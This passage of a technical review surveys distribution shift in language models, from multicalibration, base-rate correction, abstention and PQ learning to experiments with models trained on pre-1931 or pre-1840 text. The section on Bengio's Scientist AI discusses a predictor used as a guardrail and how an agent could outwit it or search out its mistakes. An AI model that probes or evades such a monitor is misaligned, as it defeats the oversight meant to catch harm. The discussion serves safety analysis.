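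If a shift falls outside the collection, Ye and Li's bound includes an extra error that grows with the distance between the actual density ratio and the nearest weight function in the collection. In their simulations, the outcome depended on five continuous variables and two binary ones that defined demographic groups. When the audit could not use the group variables, it barely reduced the bias within groups, even with flexible decision trees. When the shift followed a curved boundary in variables the audit could use, trees reduced the bias much more than simpler corrections did. Random forests often had a lower overall error than linear models but a larger bias within groups, so accuracy cannot replace an audit.

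For text, someone has to choose the subgroups. For language models, Ye and Li mention grouping inputs by clustering the model's internal representations of them or by having another language model label them. Such groups might cover changes of topic or style quite well, but they are unlikely to isolate a particular string of characters that nobody has thought of.

Even the largest possible collection of subgroups can't cover text that is absent from P, because that text contributes nothing to the audit's averages or the training loss.

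### When the right continuation changes

So far, the correct probability for each context has stayed the same and only the frequencies of contexts have changed. Multicalibration helps less with concept shift, where no single probability for a context can be right both before and after the change.

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to this case by letting the weights depend on the outcome as well as the context. They prove that if the collection includes the density ratio for every target distribution, no remapping of the model's stated probabilities (such as replacing every 90% with 70%) could improve its squared loss much on any of those targets. The guarantee covers only remappings, so the model might still be far worse than one trained for the target.

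An auditor can't simply add every imaginable concept shift to the list. A predictor that gives the true probabilities always passes the audit when the weights depend only on the context, but when they also depend on the outcome, there may be no useful predictor that passes. For instance, if one of the weights is the outcome itself, a predictor can pass only by predicting every outcome with certainty, which is impossible if the data contain any randomness.

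Training on several distributions at once doesn't remove the conflict. Verma and colleagues study predictors that minimise the worst loss over a set of distributions. In a simple case, an event happens half the time in one source and 90% of the time in another, and nothing in the context identifies the source. A constant prediction of 50% has an average loss of 1 bit on both sources, and any other prediction has a higher loss on the first. The predictor with the lowest worst-case loss therefore always gives 50%, which is calibrated on the first source and wrong by 40 points on the second. Verma and colleagues show that unequal calibration can persist even for the best possible predictor, so more data won't necessarily fix it.

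### Training a second model to predict the errors

A developer could also train a second model to predict when the first will do badly, and have the system abstain in those cases. *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) shows when the second model's predictions can improve on the first model's probabilities.

Any stated probability implies an estimate of the average loss. If the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, a prediction of 90% has a loss of 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't. If the 90% is correct, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. For the model in the table, this estimate is right on average over the familiar data, but the average loss is 0.083 on the common cases and 0.81 on the rare ones. A second model that could recognise the rare cases would predict these two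 losses instead of 0.09.

Gollakota and colleagues define the second model's advantage as the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error of the loss estimates. They prove, for predictions of yes-or-no events, that a second model can have an advantage only if the first model fails multicalibration. If the advantage is α, multicalibration fails by at least α/2 on the inputs where the two loss estimates differ. Conversely, anyone who finds a suitably weighted failure of size β can use it to build a second model with an advantage of at least β². The weighting is needed because, when the first model predicts 50%, the squared loss is 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so no second model can improve on the first model's own loss estimate, however badly calibrated that prediction is.

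The information available to the second model also matters. If it receives only the first model's probability, an advantage corresponds to a failure of ordinary calibration. If it also receives the input, an advantage corresponds to a failure of multicalibration, which the 90% model has. The second model may also have information that the first never had. The paper's example is a hospital that uses a model trained on X-rays but also has its patients' medical histories.

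The researchers tested the relationship with six kinds of predictor on two tabular datasets, one about credit defaults and the other about bank marketing. For each predictor, they trained four kinds of second model. The second models' advantage grew with the predictor's calibration error in its worst subgroup. Predictors that were well calibrated overall left almost no room for improvement, even within subgroups.

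So a successful error detector is also evidence of a repairable fault in the original model. But the result applies only to the distribution that supplies the labelled examples. If the marker never appears in those examples, the second model is no more able than the first to learn what follows it. To help with an unfamiliar shift, the second model would need different data or information, and a copy of the same model trained on the same text has neither.

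### Correcting for new base rates

Label shift, as noted earlier, is easy to repair if someone knows the new frequencies of the answers. It often arises by design. In a case-control study, researchers recruit equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so a model trained on the results learns a base rate of 50%, although the rate among real patients may be 10%. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction, which was already well known. Multiply the probability of each answer by its new base rate divided by its old one, then rescale the results so that they add up to one. For a prediction of 80%, this gives

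positive: 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16

negative: 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36

corrected probability of positive: 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.31

For example, out of 1,000 cases where a calibrated model gave 80%, 800 were positive and 200 were negative. When the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, positive cases become a fifth as common, leaving 160, and negative cases become 1.8 times as common, rising to 360. Now only 160 of the 520 cases, or 31%, are positive.

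Here calibration on familiar data is useful after a shift. The derivation in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) relies only on the model's scores, which must be calibrated but don't need to be the best possible probability for each patient. If only 700 of the 1,000 cases had been positive, the formula would still give 31% after the shift, but the correct figure would be 21%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating before such corrections.

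The new base rate is often unknown. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that the standard corrections assume a known rate and don't handle one that is unknown and keeps changing. If the rate is unknown but fixed, a method from Saerens and colleagues estimates it using only a batch of new cases, without their outcomes. The method starts from the old base rate, corrects all the predictions, takes their average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

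They tested this on artificial data with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of the first class fell to 10%, the method estimated 14.7% on average over ten runs. Accuracy rose from 90.1% without correction to 93.6% with the estimated share, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share.

The method works because the researchers built the test so that only the base rate changed. With a shift of unknown kind, the new cases alone can't show which correction is right. Suppose a model learned from the earlier clinic reports during the outbreak, when half were positive. Half of those reports mentioned fever, and the ones that did were positive 80% of the time. Later, only 26% of reports mention fever. There are at least two possible explanations:

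- The disease has become rarer, and only 10% of reports are now positive. This is label shift, and the right probability for a report that mentions fever is 31%.
- The clinic has started sending many patients with fever elsewhere, whether or not they have the disease. This is covariate shift, and the right probability is still 80%.

The share of reports with fever would be the same under both explanations. In either case, the method of Saerens and colleagues would estimate a base rate of 10% and lower the 80% prediction to 31%. If the second explanation were true, this would replace a good prediction with a bad one. A larger batch of reports wouldn't help, because the two explanations differ only in the outcomes.

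The assumption behind the correction is also hard to defend for most next-token prediction. A developer could treat each token as a possible answer and multiply its probability by the ratio of its new overall frequency to its old one. This would be right only if the distribution of text before each token stayed the same. When a model moves from newspapers to veterinary notes, "dose" becomes more common, but the text before it changes as well. The correction suits narrower tasks better, such as using a language model to sort reports into a few fixed categories.

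Choosing between the explanations for the missing fevers requires checking the outcomes of at least some of the new cases. A forecaster that learns the outcome after every prediction can keep certain guarantees even when the shift is arbitrary, but a model with fixed weights doesn't receive that information.

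## Theory: guarantees that survive an arbitrary shift

The protections described so far, such as multicalibration and the base-rate correction, all require some knowledge of the shift. A few guarantees hold for any Q, but they rely on other conditions, such as showing the predictor every outcome or letting it decline to answer.

### Learning from every outcome

Solomonoff induction, described earlier, is an example of a Bayesian mixture, a predictor that averages many candidate sources and shifts weight towards those that predict well. Suppose the true source S is among the candidates, with a starting weight of w. The mixture's probability for any text x is a sum with one term per candidate, and no term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for S:

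mixture(x) ≥ w × S(x)

Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of the true source + ln(1/w)

If the true source has a weight of one in a million, the mixture's total log loss is at most 13.8 nats higher than the source's on any text, however long. The 1,000-bit bound for Solomonoff induction is the same inequality in bits, with a weight of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

The text's statistics can change partway through, because a candidate can itself be a source that changes, for example from English to Portuguese at token 500,000. If the mixture spreads that one-in-a-million weight evenly over a million possible switching points, the right candidate has a weight of one in a trillion, and the limit rises only to 27.6 nats.

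However, the mixture can incur all the loss the bound allows on a single error. Suppose a coin always lands heads, and the mixture gives this possibility a weight of one in a million. If the rest of the weight is on a fair coin, the mixture loses at most 0.69 nats on any toss, and the 13.8 nats are spread over many tosses. If the rest is on a coin that always lands tails, the mixture loses all 13.8 nats on the first toss. As with Solomonoff induction, the bound doesn't limit the harm such an error does.

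Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who learns each outcome can stay calibrated in the long run on any sequence of yes-or-no events, even one chosen by an opponent. Their result doesn't require the true source to be among the candidates. The forecaster does have to randomise, because otherwise the opponent could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it otherwise. If events forecast at 40% have happened too often and events forecast at 50% too rarely, the forecaster can choose randomly between the two forecasts, with odds that keep its accumulated errors from growing much on average, whatever happens next. This works even if the opponent knows the odds, as long as it doesn't know which forecast was picked when it chooses the outcome.

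This doesn't prevent a serious early error either, because the guarantee is about the long run. A calibrated forecaster who says 99.9% a thousand times should be wrong about one time, and that miss could be on the forecast that mattered most.

A deployed model with fixed weights has neither guarantee. It can adjust to the earlier tokens of a document, for instance when a page turns out to be in Portuguese. But it learned how to do this from training data drawn from P, and may adjust badly on text unlike P. When the model is generating text, the earlier tokens may be its own output, which is no evidence of whether its predictions were right.

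### Declining to answer

Without feedback, no predictor can be accurate under every possible Q, since Q may consist entirely of inputs whose labels the training data do not determine. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) showed that guarantees are possible if the predictor may abstain and the learning algorithm also sees unlabelled examples from Q. In this setting, called PQ learning, the algorithm uses these and labelled examples from P to produce a classifier that answers yes, answers no or abstains on each input. The setting assumes that the correct answer for each input is the same under P and Q, and that the rule determining the answers belongs to a known class.

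PQ learning limits how often the classifier abstains under P and how often it gives a wrong answer under Q. It can't guarantee that the classifier will answer often under Q, because if everything in Q is unfamiliar, the classifier should abstain every time.

The simplest example is the class of intervals on a line, where each input is a number and the answer is yes if it lies between two unknown endpoints. Suppose the yes examples run from 4.0 to 6.0, and the nearest no examples are at 3.7 and 6.2. Everything from 4.0 to 6.0 must then be a yes, and everything below 3.7 or above 6.2 must be a no. A classifier that abstains between 3.7 and 4.0 and between 6.0 and 6.2 makes no errors under any Q. It also rarely abstains under P, because inputs drawn from P probably seldom fall in stretches that contain no training examples.

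The case where every training example is a no is harder. The interval could then lie in any of the gaps between neighbouring examples, and abstaining in all the gaps would mean abstaining on practically every new input, even when Q equals P. The algorithm instead abstains only in gaps that contain more than k of the unlabelled test examples, and answers no everywhere else. The interval can't contain a training example, so it fits inside a single gap. If the algorithm abstains in that gap, it makes no errors on the test examples, and otherwise it makes at most k.

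With 10,000 examples of each kind and k set to 100, the classifier gets at most 1% of the test examples wrong. Fewer than 100 of the roughly 10,000 gaps can contain 100 test examples, so it abstains on around 1% of P. That could rise to perhaps 6% if an opponent concentrates the test examples in the widest gaps.

The general algorithm, Rejectron, starts with any classifier from the class that fits all the training examples. It searches for a rival that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on many test examples. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no rival disagrees with the classifier on more than a small fraction ε of the test examples, not counting those where it already abstains. The true rule is a possible rival, so when the search stops, the classifier's errors on the examples it still classifies make up at most a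 fraction ε of the test examples. Each round removes more than ε of the test examples, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Because the region where the algorithm abstains is defined by so few rivals and contains no training examples, it is unlikely to have much probability under P.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier abstains on at most ε* of P and errs on at most 2ε* of Q, where

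ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

Here n is the number of examples of each kind, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible combination. It measures how flexible the class is, and it is 2 for intervals. With a million examples of each kind and δ at 1%, the limits are 1.5% for abstentions and 3.1% for errors. A similar guarantee covers a batch of test examples chosen by an opponent who has seen the classifier.

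For the guarantee to hold, the learner must see the test examples and be able to abstain. If it couldn't see them, an opponent could find a single mistake and repeat it until it filled Q. Goldwasser and colleagues trained on handwritten lower-case letters, then tested both an attack of this kind, repeating misclassified letters many times, and a natural shift, mixing in capitals. A simple variant of their algorithm stayed accurate on the letters it accepted and abstained mostly on the repeated letters or the capitals.

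In the earlier example of the rare marker, models A and B agree on a training set without the marker but disagree about the half of deployment documents that carry it. Given a sample of those documents, a similar search could find B as an alternative to A, and the system could abstain on all the marked ones without anyone knowing which model is right. But it would then abstain on half of all deployment documents. In general, the abstention rate under Q is at most the rate under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no inputs in common, and here it is about one half.

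The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models. It concerns yes-or-no questions with fixed right answers, so it excludes concept shift and text with several reasonable continuations. Large classes also need enormous samples. For a VC dimension of a billion, the formula would require about 25 trillion examples of each kind to limit abstentions under P to 10%. The guarantee also weakens when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule has an error rate of η on both distributions, no method can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions much below the order of √η, so an error rate of 1% could turn into a total of around 10%.

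### Charging for each abstention

Users may care less about abstentions under P than about the total penalty for errors and abstentions under Q. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, set a penalty of 1 for an error and a smaller penalty α for an abstention. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses the abstentions that minimize the total penalty if the worst of those rules is true. It can do this without knowing P, Q or the true rule.

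Suppose again that every training example is a no. One gap contains 30% of the test examples, and the other 70% are spread evenly over 7,000 gaps. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, and an abstention has a loss of 0.1. Answering no everywhere could give an average loss of 0.3, if the interval lies in the crowded gap. Abstaining everywhere gives 0.1. Abstaining only in the crowded gap gives 0.03, plus at most 0.0001 if the interval lies in one of the other gaps, so the algorithm does roughly that.

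Kalai and Kanade prove that the average cost per test example is at most

α × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n

The first term is roughly the loss from abstaining on only the unfamiliar inputs, if someone identified them. It is about 0.05 when α is 0.1 and the marker is in half of all documents. The second term is the usual error from learning from a limited sample, and it is much smaller than the bounds in PQ learning. The table compares the two for intervals.

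| Examples of each kind | PQ learning: abstentions under P | PQ learning: errors under Q | Kalai and Kanade: second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13% | 26% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% | 9.0% | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 0.009% |

The comparison is rough, because the PQ limits hold with 99% probability and the last column gives an average. The difference is still real, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any PQ learner needs about four times as much data to halve its limits, whereas twice as much is nearly enough to halve the second term. Kalai and Kanade avoid the harder requirement by not setting a separate limit on abstentions under P.

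Both methods rely on a routine that finds the best-fitting rule in a class. For many classes, no known routine can do this in a reasonable time. Developers could use ordinary neural-network training instead, but it isn't proven to find the best fit, so they would lose the guarantee.

### Testing the shift first

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for guarantees that an efficient algorithm can provide. Their algorithm also takes labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, but it accepts or rejects Q as a whole. If it accepts Q, its classifier has a low error rate there. The algorithm must accept whenever the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, because otherwise it could meet the guarantee by rejecting everything.

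One of the classes they study contains rules that divide space with a flat boundary. A boundary learned from examples will be slightly tilted from the true one, so the two rules disagree only in a thin wedge. The algorithm compares averages of the new inputs, such as their means and the products of their coordinates, with the values expected under P. If these match closely enough, the new inputs can't be concentrated in the wedge, and the classifier is safe to use.

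These tests are efficient because P has a simple mathematical form, such as a bell curve in many dimensions or uniformly random strings of bits. The distribution of real text resembles neither. The algorithm may also reject a harmless shift, since it only has to accept when the inputs haven't changed at all. If 1% of documents come from a new source, a PQ learner could abstain on those and answer the rest, while this algorithm might reject the whole set. It also can't detect concept shift, because it gets no labels from Q. The limit on its error is higher when no single rule fits both distributions well.

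### Stopping partway through a task

When a system takes a series of actions, an early mistake can lead it into situations absent from its training data. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. The learner imitates an expert, using recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took in a training environment. From the new environment it has recordings of the situations only, like dashcam footage from another city with no record of the steering. It has to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a rule for when to stop. The policy should rarely stop in the training environment. In the new one, it should perform about as well as the expert until it stops.

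Running Rejectron separately at every step would work, but the number of recordings it needs grows with the square of the number of steps, so a thousand-step task would need about a million times as many as a one-step task. Goel and colleagues avoid this by checking whole runs. Their algorithm picks one policy that fits the expert's recorded actions, along with a small set of validators, which are other policies that also fit those actions. The system follows the first policy until any validator disagrees with it, then stops.

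A small set of validators is enough because of a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 99 validators and one more policy, which stands in for the expert, at random from the same distribution over policies that fit the recordings. By symmetry, the extra policy has at most a 1% chance of being strictly the first of the 100 to disagree with the policy in use. So in at least 99% of runs, a validator stops the system no later than the point where the system would disagree with the stand-in. A result from game theory extends this guarantee to every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's own, which the algorithm can't identify. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on the length of the task or the number of possible policies.

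Writing text is also a series of decisions, but a language model usually picks tokens at random. Two policies that choose at random can differ slightly at every step without ever clearly disagreeing. Goel and colleagues therefore add up the differences between the policies' probabilities and stop when the total exceeds a budget. This takes more data. Even for a single decision, the number of labelled examples has to grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, so making the limit ε ten times stricter requires at least about a thousand times as many.

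The method also needs recordings of the expert in the new environment. It counts only what happens before the system stops, so a car that pulls over safely and a car that halts on a railway crossing score the same.

### Ruling out coordinated errors

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to rule out only errors that combine to cause serious harm. It analyses Scientist AI, a proposed system that the non-profit LawZero is developing. The system's core is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Most of the predictor's training text is presented as claims that somebody made, so a flat-Earth web page is evidence that somebody wrote those claims, not that they are true. Only measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts.

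Training targets a Bayesian mixture like the one described earlier, over causal models of the world. Each model's weight depends on how well it explains the data, and shorter models start with more weight. The predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the system uses it to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

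The argument assumes that the training objective reaches its minimum only at the Bayesian target, that training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, and that nobody has rigged the data or the starting weights to produce harm. It also assumes that the harm requires many coordinated errors, as when the guardrail wrongly judges a long run of dangerous actions safe.

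Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into bands by their loss, and call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, among networks with random initial weights. C is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. At any point in training,

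probability that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C × R

The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. The important question is whether C × R is small. To suggest that R is small, the paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that harms 100 users, each over 100 conversational turns that the guardrail wrongly approves. If 1% of predictors in a band would make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The paper argues that C should stay moderate because training includes no signal that favours harmful predictors.

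The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and errors in trained networks often share a cause. A predictor with one mistaken idea about manipulation might misjudge all 10,000 turns. Coordinated errors did occur in the networks that could learn either of two groups. Whichever group counts as correct, a few per cent of the networks in the first comparison learned the other, and so made a whole set of errors that training hadn't rewarded. For that pattern of errors, C × R must have been at least a few per cent. Those networks had no training signal on the combinations they got wrong, whereas Bengio and colleagues require the objective to give real weight to questions about safety. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends heavily on how well training can enforce correct answers to those questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the bound weakens if harmful errors barely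 affect the loss, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but couldn't establish it alone.

The theorem covers a change of data only in a limited sense. It measures harm by the probabilities that the Bayesian target assigns, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data gave no reason to expect. The framework also assumes that every future event follows some causal mechanism that was already at work in the past, so it allows for new situations but not new causal laws. The paper's separate argument for accuracy assumes that the predictor approaches its target on the questions it will receive in use, which is much of what a theory of distribution shift would need to prove. Even under that assumption, the predictor may be overconfident on rare questions after any finite amount of training, and the marker would be one of those questions.

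The theorem doesn't cover malicious shifts or attacks through the training data. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because an opponent can always find a way past any guardrail. Bengio also said that the guarantee requires training a model from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing model with the new objective might make it more honest, but the proof wouldn't cover it, so the theorem doesn't apply to today's base models.

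*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the consequences of Scientist AI succeeding haven't been thought through. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a problem closer to the theorem, which is that an agent could outwit the guardrail meant to check it if the guardrail was trained with much less computing power. Bengio agreed, though he expects a guardrail to need less computing power because its task is narrower. An agent that searches for the guardrail's mistakes would create a malicious shift. Bengio proposes to train the agent and the guardrail together, and to have the guardrail reject any question on which it estimates its error is large. But the guardrail would have to learn to make those estimates from data too, so they could be just as wrong on inputs the data don't cover.

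## Experiments: models trained on the text of one period and tested on another

The theorems show how badly a predictor could do after a shift, but not how badly real ones do. To measure that, researchers can train a model on text up to a certain year and test it on text from later years. This is a good test because the shift occurs naturally and isn't designed to make a model fail, and because most documents carry a date. The passage of time causes both covariate shift, as new topics and words appear, and concept shift, as when the answer to who is president changes.

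### Surprise at later events

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe talkie, a base model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They computed its log loss on each of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature and averaged the results by decade. The idea came from Duderstadt and Helm (2026), who argue in *A Model of the Language Process* that language models should treat language as something that changes over time.

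Levine and colleagues measured the loss, which they call surprisingness, in bits per byte. This is the total log loss of a text in bits, divided by its length in bytes. An English letter usually takes one byte.

bits per byte = log loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Loss per byte is easier to compare between models than loss per token, because each vocabulary splits text differently. One model may encode "helicopter" as one token and another as three, but both assign a probability to the whole word, which is always ten bytes long. Small differences per byte add up quickly. If the loss on a 100-byte description rises from 1.0 to 1.4 bits per byte, the probability the model assigns to the description falls by a factor of about a trillion.

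Talkie's average loss rose after the 1930 cutoff, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes those two decades as the peak. The levelling off is unsurprising, because a description of an event in 2005 is still mostly ordinary English, which talkie can predict, and events of 1970 and 2005 are equally absent from its training text.

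That chart has no modern model for comparison, so some of the rise could be because later events are harder for any model to predict. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test that included one. They trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on text from 1700 to 1913, and tested it and other period models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. The period models' loss rose after their cutoffs, while the loss of Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. Llama was probably trained on those timelines, which would help keep its loss flat.

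*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) used a tighter control by taking the test passages for both sides of the cutoff from a single work. Liu trained a model on classical Chinese books selected as composed before 1840 and tested it on a history of the years 1645 to 1911, compiled between 1914 and 1927. To allow for differences in difficulty, Liu also divided the model's loss on each set of passages by a modern model's loss on the same passages. This relative loss was 1.38 times as high on passages about events after 1840 as on passages about events up to 1820. For four other modern models, the same figure was between 0.99 and 1.01.

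The relative loss rose gradually, from 0.88 for the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s, 1.20 for the 1840s and 1.45 at the end of the period. The rise began before 1840 because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the training text stop in 1820. Liu then trained three smaller models on collections that end at different dates. Adding later court records to the collection that ends in 1840 reduced the before-and-after ratio from 1.33 to 1.16, and the losses of the models with and without those records diverged starting in the 1820s, where the records begin. The rise in loss therefore follows the coverage of the sources, and a single cutoff year describes it only roughly.

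### Fluent answers about an unknown future

A period model might also have a high loss on later text simply because it is a poor model. Kocur (2026) tested this in *Wieszcz-XIX* with models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Kocur wrote a sentence for each of 14 terms from the period and 14 later terms, then compared the largest period model's loss on these sentences, in bits per byte, with that of two modern Polish base models.

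| Model | Parameters | Period terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period model | 349 million | 0.89 | 3.95 |
| Bielik (modern) | 1.6 billion | 1.39 | 1.26 |
| papuGaPT2 (modern) | 124 million | 1.50 | 1.22 |

The period model does better than both modern models on period terms and much worse on later ones. A difference in overall quality wouldn't produce this pattern. Kocur had used some of the later terms to filter modern documents out of the training text, which might have exaggerated the result. But the model's loss was just as high, at 4.00, on 14 new terms that the filter hadn't used, such as the Polish words for penicillin and supermarket.

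The period model's loss varied widely between terms. It was 8.17 bits per byte on NKWD, the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, but only 0.73 on the Polish for "second world war", because each word in that phrase was ordinary in 1900. A low loss on a phrase therefore doesn't mean that the training text mentioned what the phrase refers to.

Kocur had the model complete sentences about later events, and its completions were fluent but wrong. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It had Poland joining the European Union in 1669 through a dynastic union. Kocur used only eight such prompts, but other period models behave similarly. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) report that a model trained only on text from 1800 to 1875 described a computer as a "hypertrophied lung". According to The Decoder,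 a version of talkie tuned for conversation gave users answers that described a second world war as unlikely, though they also included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe.

In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of models with yearly training cutoffs from 1999 to 2024 and gave each one a list of American presidents with the final name missing. No model named a president elected after its cutoff. The models with cutoffs from 2005 to 2009 answered "George W." for the elections of 2008, 2016, 2020 and 2024. The models were instruction-tuned and also made mistakes about elections before their cutoffs, so not every wrong answer is due to the shift.

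Models trained mainly on recent text can also fail when tested on the past. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past by comparing the probabilities they give to possible answers. The talkie base model had the best overall score. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than random guessing because they gave modern-sounding answers a higher probability than authentic ones. Fine-tuning on period text greatly improved one weak modern model.

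### Separating ignorance from weaker ability

Comparing period models with each other can't show how much of their weakness comes from the cutoff. Luo and colleagues found that talkie scored 56% on a set of easy school science questions, while TypewriterLM scored 43%. Talkie's cutoff is 17 years later, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters and almost five times as much training text.

Levine and colleagues therefore built a twin of talkie, with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained on modern web pages. Talkie scored lower than the twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930 roughly halved the gap, so the rest needs a different explanation. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

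Levine and colleagues suspect scanning errors and differences in subject matter. All of talkie's training text came from paper, and software that converts scanned pages to text makes many mistakes. In a controlled experiment, models trained on such conversions of pre-1931 texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer conversion software is more accurate, but tends to insert modern facts. Old books and court cases also cover a different range of topics from the modern web, a shift that may have little to do with the passage of time.

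A third problem is text from after the cutoff that leaks into the training data through wrong publication dates or later introductions to old books. Talkie has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks would lower its loss on later events, so the measured rise in loss is probably too small. If most of the leaked text concerns the 1930s and 1940s, it could also partly explain why the rise is most pronounced in the 1950s and 1960s.

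Removing leaks is difficult. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty mentioned in their opening lines, and so mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Most of the resulting collection predated 1644, but it also contained twentieth-century writing. Liu's improved version still includes at least four books apparently composed after 1840.

With commercial models, it's even harder to identify the effect of time. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested nine current models on puzzles posted online. All of them scored 6 to 24 percentage points lower on puzzles posted after April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier. The models might have seen the older puzzles in training, or the newer puzzles might be harder. Grok 4.7 had the largest drop, and its stated cutoff is June 2026, so lack of exposure can't explain that drop.

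### Learning Python from examples

A programming test gives the clearest sign that period models can handle some unfamiliar text. Levine and colleagues gave pairs of period and modern models a standard test of writing short programs in Python, a language that first appeared in 1991. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and a model passed a problem if at least one of its 100 attempts was correct.

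The period models did far worse than the modern ones, which had code in their training data, but they improved slowly as training compute increased. Their correct answers were all either one-line programs or small changes to a program in the prompt. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing only a plus sign to a minus sign.

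Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copies the code in its prompt with small random changes could also find that edit within 100 attempts. The improvement with scale is better evidence, since it shows that something learned from pre-1931 text becomes more useful for writing code, even though that text contains no programs.

### Loss across years of web text

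Most deployed models face gaps of months or years, and Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the loss over gaps of this size. They used three large collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. For each year in each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens, and then tested every model on every year of the same collection. They measured the excess loss:

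excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Here L(s, t) is the average log loss, on text from year t, of a model trained on text from year s. Both terms in the formula contain the entropy of the text from year t, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves the difference between the two models' KL divergences. This difference measures how much worse the model trained on year s fits the text than the model trained on year t.

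In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was also larger when models trained on earlier text were tested on later text than the reverse. Thomas and colleagues say only that this difference makes sense because time runs in one direction, but the KL divergence may explain it.

Suppose a new name makes up one token in ten million in an earlier year and one in 10,000 in a later year, and each model has learned the frequency in its own year. On the later text, the earlier model's loss is about 10 bits higher than the later model's each time the name appears, a net average increase of 0.00085 bits per token. On the earlier text, the later model assigns one ten-thousandth of its probability to a name that hardly ever appears, which raises its average loss by about 0.00014 bits per token, a sixth as much. Names that fall out of use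 have the opposite effect, but people keep writing about the past and old pages stay online, so new names probably matter more than lost ones.

Some of the change comes from how Common Crawl, which supplied the pages, collected them. It expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. AI-written text may also contribute. According to an automatic detector, its share was flat until ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and then rose sharply, but the trend began years earlier, so AI-written text can't explain all of it. Each result comes from a single training run with a fairly small model.

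Test scores can rise or fall as the material gets newer. Thomas and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-5.6 did worse on more recent papers when matching citations to sources, but better on more recent articles when answering questions about the news. In both cases, old scores predicted new ones poorly. Across 19 open models and 12 sets of dated tasks, the previous year's score predicted each year's score with about a third less error than the average of all earlier years did. Calibration measurements may go out of date similarly, but the study measured only task performance.

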